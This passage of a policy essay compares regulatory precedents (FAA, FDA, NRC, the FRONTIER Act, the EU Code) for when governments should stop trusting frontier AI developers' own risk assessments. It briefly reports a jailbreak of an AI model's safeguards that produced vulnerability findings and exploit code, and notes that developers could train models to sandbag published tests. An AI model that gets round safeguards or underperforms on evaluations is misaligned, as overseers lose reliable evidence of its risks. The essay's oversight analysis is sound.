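The second condition would carry over to AI most easily. It depends on whether a fault made the danger assessment unreliable, which separates sloppy paperwork from bad testing. The first is harder to apply, because drug laboratories work under detailed regulations and no comparable rulebook exists for testing frontier models. The third is the easiest for a timid official to abuse, because the official can nearly always say that one more warning might work. But drug companies can usually take their work to another laboratory, whereas a frontier developer both makes and tests its models. Ending reliance on it would therefore do more damage, which is a reason to make officials try lesser measures first.

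### What the FAA did about Boeing

Boeing is a hard test for discretion, because the FAA had the power to take back delegated work long before it used that power. The work it had delegated to Boeing included issuing airworthiness certificates, the final confirmation that a newly built plane matches its approved design and is safe to fly.

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. After the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when many other countries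 had already done so. The FAA did not announce until November 2019, eight months into the grounding, that it would issue every new 737 MAX's airworthiness certificate itself.

With the 787, the FAA acted before anybody died, but still late. Boeing found production faults, including gaps where fuselage sections joined, and stopped deliveries in May 2021. The FAA took back the authority to issue the planes' airworthiness certificates about nine months later, in February 2022.

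Taking back the certificates may not have addressed the right problem. The fault behind the 737 MAX crashes was in the design, which the FAA had already approved, so a plane could match the design perfectly and still be dangerous. In January 2024, more than four years after the FAA began issuing the certificates itself, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it were missing when the plane left the factory. Having the regulator give the final approval instead of the company did not help much if the regulator could not see what the company had done earlier on the production line. An AI supervisor that took over only the last review before release could easily make the same mistake.

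In September 2025 the FAA restored part of Boeing's authority, letting it issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes. Boeing and the FAA would issue them in alternate weeks. The FAA said it had reviewed Boeing's production quality, and that the change would free its inspectors to watch production more closely.

The FAA used its discretion slowly but with some care. It took back one function for two kinds of plane and left the rest of Boeing's ODA in place, which a fixed rule might not have allowed. If its only option had been to cancel the whole ODA of one of the world's two big airliner makers, the FAA might well have done nothing. But although it was free to act for any reason, it did not act early, and by the time it acted, the crashes had given it better evidence than an AI supervisor would want to wait for.

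### The nineteen-day shutdown

The opposite danger is that officials act fast without explaining themselves. The clearest example is the Commerce Department's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026. The order shows how American officials have used broad discretion over a frontier developer, although it was not a revocation, since Anthropic's other models stayed on sale and Anthropic went on assessing them.

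On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

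The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those on its own staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

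Accounts differ on how much Lutnick explained. Dawn carried a Reuters report that his letter cited a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), from Bloomberg, reports that he cited export laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. On the day of the directive, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter lacked specifics and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. These accounts are consistent if Lutnick named a legal ground but left out the evidence for it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's position that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had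 failed to respond seriously.

The legal basis was also new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department had long held that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

Anthropic mainly disputed what the jailbreak proved. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything, because nobody knows how to make safeguards that cannot be bypassed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the comparison with other models is the right one. A supervisor using judgment could have made that comparison, which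 a fixed trigger of "somebody bypasses the safeguards" would have left out. If the Commerce Department made it, the department did not explain the result in its letter to the company.

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, nineteen days after the order.

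By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the withdrawal on an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that his letter also mentioned Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively.

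It is still hard to tell which of these was enough. Anthropic says that researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier may have mattered less than the promises. Another developer in the same position would not know whether to fix its model or offer concessions.

A supervisor that does not explain its decisions also invites suspicion about its motives. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. This does not show that the June order was retaliation, but the government could have answered that suspicion much better if it had published its criteria in advance and applied them to every developer.

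### A review process with unpublished rules

The Anthropic order was a one-off, but the administration was also building a regular process. The White House order of June 2 called for a voluntary framework for government access to models before release, and officials were intervening before that framework existed. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer. De Mooy puts the restricted period at two weeks.

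The administration finished the framework in August and showed it to a group of leading companies. Forlini (2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. According to Nolan, it reportedly covers closed models (whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks. But a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A mixed group of officials would run the reviews, with no single agency in charge.

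Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that it is voluntary in name only. Rep. Lori Trahan said oversight belonged in a civilian agency, where people could see and question it. In a September letter to the president, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies asked for publication. Semafor counted more than two dozen signatories to the letter, from the left and the right.

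On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy also sued for disclosure of the framework and the legal authority behind it (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government produced 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The administration had still not published it by mid-October, when Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

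The government has some good reasons for secrecy. A published test of cyberattack skills could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. These are reasons to hide the test questions, but much weaker reasons to hide who decides, how long a review can last or what a company can do if it disagrees. De Mooy points out that the government has published thresholds for encryption strength in its export rules for decades while keeping its assessment methods classified.

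### Notice, reasons, appeal and a way back

Few of these critics want to take the power away altogether. In its statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A supporter of discretion can accept such a process and still leave the final decision to an official.

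Such a process would start with notice. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick questions, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked when officials first told Anthropic of their concerns, and whether the company got the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order. Aviation has a workable rule for this, though it covers certificates rather than delegations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires the FAA to give a certificate holder its reasons and a chance to answer before acting, except in an emergency. Emergencies should be rarer when the supervisor only stops relying on a developer's own assessments than when it stops a model.

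Written reasons would have helped most in June. An FDA order disqualifying a laboratory has to state the basis for the decision. De Mooy proposes something similar for AI reviews, with a short list of possible outcomes, a written explanation for each, and redactions only where national security requires them. Reasons would also make cases easier to compare, because a supervisor that stopped relying on one developer's assessments over a narrow jailbreak, but forgave another developer for one, would have to explain the difference.

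De Mooy wants a time limit on each review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. That makes sense for a delay before release, because without a limit an official could block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. It would work badly for a reasoned decision to stop relying on a developer's own assessments, because the passing of 90 days is no evidence that the developer has become better at testing. A law could let an emergency suspension lapse unless the supervisor confirms it in writing, but keep a full revocation in place until the developer meets the conditions for restoration.

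Appeals need somebody independent to hear them. *Certificate actions appealable to the National Transportation Safety Board*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a company appeal to that board, a separate agency, if the FAA revokes its certificate to manufacture planes. The provision on ODAs includes no right of appeal, presumably because a company that loses its ODA loses only permission to do the FAA's work. An AI developer's permission to assess itself would also be the supervisor's to give, but losing it could delay every model the developer makes, which seems serious enough to justify an appeal. The reviewers would need technical skill, security clearances and no financial ties to the few companies involved, so finding them could be difficult.

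The FDA's rule for restoration is the best of the precedents here. A disqualified laboratory explains in writing why it should be reinstated and what it has done to stop the problem from recurring, and the FDA can insist on an inspection first. A supervisor could also adapt the FAA's alternate weeks by having the developer and an outside team assess the same models separately, then restoring permission once their conclusions had agreed on several models. With only a few major releases a year, that could take a long time.

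All of these protections guard against false alarms. They give the developer several ways to contest a revocation, but nobody can appeal when a supervisor keeps trusting a developer whose testing is poor. They could even encourage inaction, since revoking would require notices, hearings and a written decision, while doing nothing would require no paperwork. One remedy would be to make the supervisor also give written reasons whenever it receives serious evidence against a developer and decides not to act.

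## The case for automatic review followed by a decision

A law could use a two-stage trigger, which would make the supervisor respond without dictating the result. An objective event, such as the theft of a model's weights, would automatically require a new review of the developer's risk assessment by a fixed date. An official would then read the findings and decide whether to keep relying on the developer.

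The FRONTIER Act and the EU's Code of Practice both make some reviews compulsory, but neither has an official decide afterward whether the developer may go on assessing itself. American nuclear regulation has a fuller version of this process and has long used it.

A two-stage trigger makes false alarms less harmful, because a sound developer that triggers one is reviewed instead of losing its permission. The law can therefore use earlier and weaker warning signs. GAO's statistical model of bank failures, for instance, would raise too many false alarms to justify closing a bank, but it could easily justify examining one. The trigger still has to be objective, or an official could avoid starting the review.

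### Who has to prove what

In one variant, the supervisor keeps accepting the developer's assessments during the review and can stop only if it shows that the developer's judgment is unsound. In the other, the supervisor stops accepting the assessments as soon as the event occurs, and the developer has to show that they are sound.

| How the review ends | If reliance continued during the review | If the supervisor suspended reliance |
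| --- | --- | --- |
| The assessment was sound | Reliance continues | Reliance resumes |
| The assessment was unsound | The official may end reliance | The official may make the suspension permanent |
| The reviewers cannot tell | Reliance continues | The suspension continues |
| The review never finishes | Reliance continues | The suspension continues |

Inconclusive reviews could be common in AI. Suppose a developer reported that its model gave little help to amateur hackers, and somebody then used the model in a serious attack. The developer says the attacker was already an expert. If the logs are incomplete and the reviewers disagree about how much the model contributed, the outcome would depend on which side has the burden of proof.

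One argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it holds most of the evidence. If the supervisor has to prove its case, a developer with something to hide gains by answering slowly and narrowly. Making the developer prove its case instead gives it a strong reason to share that evidence.

The opposing argument is that nobody can prove a model lacks a dangerous ability, since a better prompt might still bring it out. A developer that had to prove this would never get its permission back, so the suspension would amount to automatic revocation. The law could avoid this by requiring the developer to show only that its tests were competent and that its conclusion followed from them. A careful developer could do that even if the conclusion later proved wrong.

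Suspension also requires somebody else to assess the developer's models in the meantime. If nobody can, the supervisor will have to choose between delaying every new release and accepting the developer's own assessments again.

### The FRONTIER Act's four weeks

The FRONTIER Act contains the beginnings of a two-stage trigger for very large developers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the independent verifier must file a supplemental report if new information, emergent capabilities (abilities that show up in a model unexpectedly) or a material change to a model leads it to any of these conclusions:

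- The developer's risk mitigation is no longer acceptable, although an earlier report found that it was.
- The fixes that the verifier recommended earlier would no longer be enough.
- Something the developer told the government after an earlier assessment is no longer accurate or is materially misleading.

The verifier must also assess whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk and list any further fixes. The bill sets a deadline for each step.

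| Latest day | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The verifier reaches its conclusion |
| 7 | The verifier sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer |
| 14 | The developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do |
| 21 | The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| 28 | The developer sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary |

This timetable is quick, but two steps have no deadline. It starts only when the verifier reaches a conclusion, which is a matter of judgment, so a verifier could take three months to reach one without missing a deadline. On day 28 the Under Secretary has a file but no deadline for making a decision. Throughout the process the developer continues to assess its own models. If it replies late, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day. For a company with revenue above $5 billion over three years, a month's delay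 would cost at most about $30 million, which might be cheaper than giving a damaging answer on time.

The Under Secretary could also order an ad hoc assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, check whether the developer has carried out recommended fixes, or monitor a significant change in risk, including after a critical safety incident. These purposes cover most of the reasons a supervisor would want a second look. But the bill never requires the Under Secretary to order an ad hoc assessment, and it sets no deadline for finishing one. It also does not require a different verifier, so the organization that missed a problem could end up reviewing its own work.

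Congress could turn these provisions into a two-stage trigger with fairly small changes. It could make the ad hoc assessment mandatory after the more objective kinds of critical safety incident, require a verifier that did not work on the original assessment, and give the Under Secretary a deadline for deciding whether the developer's judgment still counts.

The bill puts the burden of proof for emergency orders on the government. A developer has 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. If the Secretary does nothing further, the order lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. That burden seems right for an order that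 takes a product off the market. Ending reliance on a developer's own risk assessments is usually a milder step, so there is less reason to make the government prove everything.

### Updates and exemptions in the EU Code

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code that deals with the most advanced models, a developer writes some of its own triggers. Before releasing a model, it must prepare a report for the AI Office that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. For instance, a company that wrote that its argument depends on the model having no access to laboratory equipment would find it hard to deny that connecting the model to a laboratory called for a new assessment.

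The Code gives other examples of grounds for an update:

- The model's abilities or tendencies change materially, perhaps through further training or new tools.
- People start using it in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
- Better testing methods appear, or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

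The ground about similar models is unusually broad, because one company's accident can oblige its competitors to look again at their own models.

If the developer is deliberately changing a model already on sale, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time". It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model qualifies for the exemption described below. It gives the AI Office each update within five business days of approving it internally.

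The developer must separately review its whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is inadequate or that the company has not been following it. This review comes closer to testing whether the company is a good assessor, because a weak framework can undermine the assessment of every model.

In all these cases, the developer decides whether the grounds for a review exist and then does the review itself. The Code therefore requires a new self-assessment, and an official makes a decision only if the Commission uses its separate enforcement powers under the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those powers were to begin on August 2, 2026, so there is little experience yet of what happens when an update is late or lacks detail.

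The exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. In a talk on *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of Anthropic training its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at the same time. If Anthropic can demonstrate that Opus is safe, and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little extra work to do for them.

The assessed model serves as a "safe reference model". It must have been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on sale before the Commission published the chapter. The developer must know it in detail, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. To qualify for a given risk, the new model has to meet three conditions:

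1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause that kind of harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, and has no other reason, that would suggest a material increase in the risk.

If a model qualifies, its developer does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. The developer can also be exempt from publishing a summary of the model report and, if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, from the six-monthly updates.

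This relief can lapse. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another that fits. If it cannot, it must treat the exempted model as subject to the full Code and complete every part of the assessment it had skipped. The Code puts the burden on the developer and fixes the consequence of failure in advance, which the FRONTIER Act's supplemental reports do not do.

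But the exempted model can stay on sale under its lighter duties for those six months. The developer makes the initial judgment about whether a reference model still qualifies, and it has little incentive to notice when one doesn't. The exemption avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it lets an error in one assessment spread to every model that depends on that assessment.

### Green, white, yellow and red

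The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on the companies that run nuclear power plants to do most of their own safety checks. Since 2000 it has used the reactor oversight process to decide when a plant needs closer oversight. GAO's *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006) describes a graded approach, in which the NRC combines its own inspections with numerical indicators of a plant's performance.

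The operators report the indicators themselves. One is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's running time. Up to three is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red. The NRC also colors inspectors' findings by safety significance, from green for minor issues to red for those of high importance. For many findings, it estimates how much the problem increased the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green. White starts at one in a million, yellow at one in 100,000 and red at one in 10,000.

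The NRC then looks up its response in a table called the action matrix. Below is a simplified version of the matrix used in the early 2000s. An "area" is one of seven aspects of safety, such as emergency preparedness.

| The plant's results | The NRC's response |
| --- | --- |
| All green | Routine inspections only |
| One or two whites, in different areas | An extra inspection, focused on the operator's own analysis of the cause |
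| Two whites in one area, or one yellow | A broader inspection that also looks for related problems |
| One red, several yellows, or serious problems in several areas | An inspection of the whole plant, and usually a formal demand or order |
| Unacceptable performance overall | The plant may not operate |

In all but the bottom row, the plant normally keeps running during the review. The color triggers an inspection without anyone having to accuse the operator, and the inspectors then find out how bad the problem is. This is the variant in which reliance continues while scrutiny rises in steps. The system still requires judgment, since the NRC has to decide what counts as unacceptable performance and senior officials can approve departures from the matrix. But inspectors don't have to argue for a closer look at a plant with a yellow result.

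### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the reactor's steel lid. The NRC (2002) described it as 4 to 5 inches wide, 7 inches long and about 6 inches deep. Acidic cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through the lid to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold back the reactor's pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

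If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) concludes that the core would probably have melted if the backup safety systems had also failed. In a June 2002 letter to Congress, the NRC reported calculations that the emergency cooling systems could have handled the leak.

The oversight process had given no warning. According to GAO, the NRC consistently rated the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, a "good performer" in the years when the corrosion was probably growing, which led to fewer inspections and fewer questions. Inspectors at the plant had seen acid deposits on the reactor lid and air monitors clogged with the same material, but they did not recognize the significance of these signs or fully report them. The NRC had a numerical indicator for coolant leaks, but it counted only leakage from identified sources, and FirstEnergy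 was not correctly identifying the source of the deposits. The NRC gave the failure at Davis-Besse a red rating in 2003, about a year after the hole was discovered.

The colors were only partly to blame. An NRC presentation dates the start of the new process to April 2, 2000, less than two years before the discovery, and the corrosion had probably begun under the older system. But the new process had the same central weakness. A plant with good results got less attention, which made it less likely that anyone would discover the results were wrong. A frontier developer with a clean record could likewise get less scrutiny and so keep that record, particularly if most of it came from the developer's own reports.

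A review prompted by an event at another plant finally led to the discovery. In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in similar tubes. The NRC and the industry identified 12 reactors that already had cracking or were highly likely to develop it, including Davis-Besse. That August, the NRC asked their operators to plan to inspect by December 31 or explain why their reactors were safe without an inspection. The operators of 10 of the 12 planned to inspect by the deadline.

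FirstEnergy asked to wait until its scheduled refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002 and supplied evidence that the plant could safely keep running. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the deadline. After months of discussion, the two sides compromised on a mid-February shutdown, and FirstEnergy found the hole soon afterward.

So the first stage of the trigger worked. Cracks at another plant are a fairly objective event, and they forced a review of a reactor whose own record showed nothing alarming. The second stage went much worse. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so it used its guidance for license amendments. It initially found that Davis-Besse did not meet several of the safety factors in that guidance, but it still allowed the delay and did not explain why in writing for more than a year. GAO's consultants judged the agency's risk estimate too low, and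 even that estimate exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepted.

After the hole became public, the NRC moved to the stricter variant. In a letter of March 13, it required FirstEnergy to get its approval before restarting the plant. The NRC also suspended its ordinary oversight process there, and a special panel decided what the company had to complete before the agency would consider a restart. The plant stayed closed until March 2004. Few AI supervisors would want to impose a two-year suspension, but the NRC could at least be confident that FirstEnergy would not delay the work.

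GAO also thought the process could not detect a decline in an operator's approach to safety before a serious problem developed. The NRC at first resisted GAO's recommendation to look for early signs, arguing that this would draw it into managing the plants. By 2006 the NRC was changing the process to take account of safety culture, meaning the attitudes and habits that affect how seriously an organization treats safety. GAO's testimony that year, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reported that some industry officials feared "undue subjectivity" because safety culture is hard to measure. Their concern was reasonable, but the numerical indicators gave less warning than FirstEnergy's decision, made partly to save money, to put off a modification that would have made the reactor lid easier to inspect.

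### What happens when the deadline passes

A critic of two-stage triggers might say that even with compulsory reviews, regulators could still avoid acting, because a review gives them a respectable way to postpone a decision, as it did at Davis-Besse. While the review continues, the official can say the agency is taking the matter seriously, and the developer can keep offering new evidence. When GAO reported in 2004, the NRC had in its 28 years issued only one enforcement order to shut an operating plant, after finding control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in 1987.

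Supporters can answer that a deadline should have a consequence. The NRC's December 31 date had none, because the bulletin that set it required operators to reply but not to inspect. If the law had closed any listed reactor that missed the date, FirstEnergy would have needed a written exemption, and NRC officials would have had to defend keeping the plant open instead of defending its closure. Delay would then have worked against the company, even with the same facts and the same officials.

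For AI, the consequence of a missed deadline should depend on who missed it. If the developer has not handed over its test records in time, the supervisor should stop relying on its assessments until the records arrive. Otherwise a slow developer would do better than a prompt one. The right response is less clear if the developer has met every deadline but the supervisor has not decided. Suspending the developer would punish it for the government's delay, while clearing it would reward an official who wanted to avoid deciding.

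One workable default would let the outside reviewer's conclusion take effect unless the official overrules it in writing. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, the verifier gives an opinion by day 21. Congress could give the Under Secretary until, say, day 60 to decide. If the Under Secretary missed that date, the developer would keep its permission after a favorable opinion and lose it after an unfavorable one.

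This would give a lot of power to a verifier hired by the developer, which might hesitate to write an unfavorable opinion for fear of losing its client. The government would also need enough experts to overrule a flawed opinion before the deadline. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter urged the AI Office to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, even though they expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

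## The case against granting a permission at all

Fixed rules, official discretion and two-stage triggers are all ways for a government to stop accepting a developer's risk assessments after it has started. Some people would rather the government never accepted them in the first place. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the advocacy groups that wrote to the president in September, wants the government to examine every frontier developer from the outset. The researchers behind California's "trust but verify" policy want developers to publish their assessments and others to check them, without the government certifying anyone as a trustworthy assessor. Neither was arguing about a revocable permission, but both have reasons not to want one.

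### Examining every developer from the outset

ARI set out its plan in August 2026 in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The plan would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would still write safety frameworks and test their own models, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks, and government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies' safety practices. Examiners can learn from a test that a model has crossed a threshold without the developer responding, or from an inspection that the developer never ran the tests it promised.

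Under the plan, a developer complies if it follows its published framework, and the framework is adequate if it meets the federal standards. If a company promised to test for cyberattack skills before each release, and did so with tests that were far too easy, it would be complying with an inadequate framework. ARI would eventually let private verifiers check compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. The FRONTIER Act would instead have a very large developer hire a verifier to judge whether its approach is good enough.

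Compliance checks would move to private verifiers in three phases.

| Phase | First examiner | Second examiner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | The government | None |
| Two | The government | An accredited verifier that the developer chooses |
| Three | An accredited verifier that the developer chooses | An accredited verifier that the government assigns |

The shift would happen separately in each of five risk areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, the regulator would first have to certify, against fixed criteria, that enough accredited verifiers exist. Even in phase three, the government would do some of the examinations itself, partly so that its staff could still reproduce the verifiers' work.

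ARI applies its objective test at the point where the government starts to rely on somebody else. This is sensible, because without a test there, an official under pressure to save money could hand over the work too early. But ARI leaves the criteria for later, and they will be hard to write. The number of verifiers and their staff is easy to count, but it wouldn't show whether they can find a dangerous ability that the developer missed.

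The plan also needs triggers for examinations between the scheduled ones. ARI would allow a "for-cause" examination after an incident report, a whistleblower's disclosure or a marked difference between two examiners' findings. A developer's filings on how far it has automated its own research could also prompt one. These reasons to look more closely resemble the first stage of a two-stage trigger. But the regulator would not have to examine the developer, so an official could still fail to act on a whistleblower's complaint.

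ARI is much stricter about disputed safeguards. If somebody questions whether a safeguard is good enough, ARI calls for the developer to stop building or deploying the model until the question is settled. This would work almost like an automatic suspension, and its effect would depend heavily on who could start a dispute, since experts can dispute nearly any safeguard.

### Approval before release

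A government could also require its approval for each model, as it does for each new medicine. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write it. The paper said licensing was justified only for the most dangerous AI activities, and that it could overburden developers of the models that existed then. The government could take a licence away if the developer stopped meeting the safety standards. But the licence would be permission to release a model, and the developer would never have had permission to decide for itself that the model was safe enough.

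Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto based on the results. They note that a drug company earns most from its newest products and will need approval for the next ones, so it has a strong reason to keep the regulator's good opinion. The same would presumably be true of an AI developer that releases several models a year. A developer caught running careless tests could expect the regulator to review its later models more slowly and with more suspicion, even without a formal trigger.

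But a regulator that approves products still relies on the company. The FDA makes the final judgment on a drug, but drug companies arrange their own trials and submit most of the evidence. The FDA therefore needs the power, described earlier, to disqualify a laboratory whose results it no longer trusts. An AI regulator that decided whether to approve each model would need a similar power, unless it ran all the tests itself.

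Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval would suit frontier AI yet. A drug is a fixed molecule, whereas further training or new tools can change what an AI model does after approval. Researchers also know many of the ways drugs cause harm, such as liver damage, and can measure those harms in large trials, but there is no large sample of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one. They allow that better tests and more experience with lighter rules could solve these problems, as happened with drugs over most of a century. They also acknowledge that waiting could let the worst risks cause lasting damage before regulators have learned enough.

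Approval can also weaken a regulator's leverage. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. A regulator that approves an AI model on condition that the developer keeps testing it should expect similar trouble, so it would need to decide in advance what to do if the developer doesn't run the tests.

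### Whether the government could do the work

All this requires examiners, and the American government has few. CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tested Anthropic's safeguards in June, is now called CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it is "tiny", has no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

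Too few staff is probably an easier problem to fix than too little skill. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but they cover thousands of banks. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so the 100 staff that experts recommended for the EU's AI Office are a better guide. It is harder to find 100 people who can bring out a model's hidden abilities as well as the developer's own testers can. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory.

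The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a quicker source of expertise. The Defense Department could designate federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors under the June executive order. The centers already have technical staff and secure buildings, and they don't depend on developers for money. They could also catch mistakes by the director of the National Security Agency, who both sets and applies the standard for a "covered" model. But because the order is voluntary and limited to cyber abilities, the centers could replace only a small part of developers' own risk assessment.

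ARI admits that the government "probably cannot sustain the throughput" needed to examine every developer continuously in every area. With six developers and five areas of risk, a single round would take 30 examinations, and more if each new model needed its own. Phase two would not reduce that number, because the government would still examine every developer in every area while also supervising the verifiers. The workload would fall only in phase three, and ARI is not sure that enough verifiers will ever exist for that to happen.

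Government examiners can also be wrong, as they may have been about Fable 5, which officials reportedly approved for release shortly before the Commerce Secretary restricted it. When a developer makes a mistake like that, the government can turn to somebody else, but it is much less clear who should take over when the government's own examiners make one. ARI's plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, with a GAO review beforehand, but that is a slow way to discover that the examiners do poor work. The second examiner in phase two would be a faster check.

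For the next few years, then, the government could probably examine a few developers closely in one or two areas. Cyberattacks are the obvious area to start with. Elsewhere it would keep accepting developers' conclusions, whatever the law called the arrangement, and it would still need grounds for deciding when to stop accepting them.

### The argument for disclosure and verification

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposing approach. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it around the time he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill. The report starts from what the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, calls an "evidence dilemma": rules written on thin evidence may be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence could leave society unprepared if AI abilities suddenly jump. In 2025, some experts thought AI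 could cause society-wide harm within months, while others thought such risks were decades away.

Bommasani and colleagues favored policies that produce evidence, such as published safety information, access for outside researchers, protection for whistleblowers and reports of harmful incidents. They did not endorse a particular bill, and they did not think publication was enough. Tobacco companies' own research showed that smoking was harmful, yet they spent decades casting doubt on that finding. Oil companies publicly played down warming that their own scientists had predicted fairly accurately. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that someone independent has to check what companies say, though they were careful not to accuse AI developers of the same conduct.

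*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, applies this reasoning to California's law, SB 53. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the developers' claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, but they do not think SB 53 should be the final policy.

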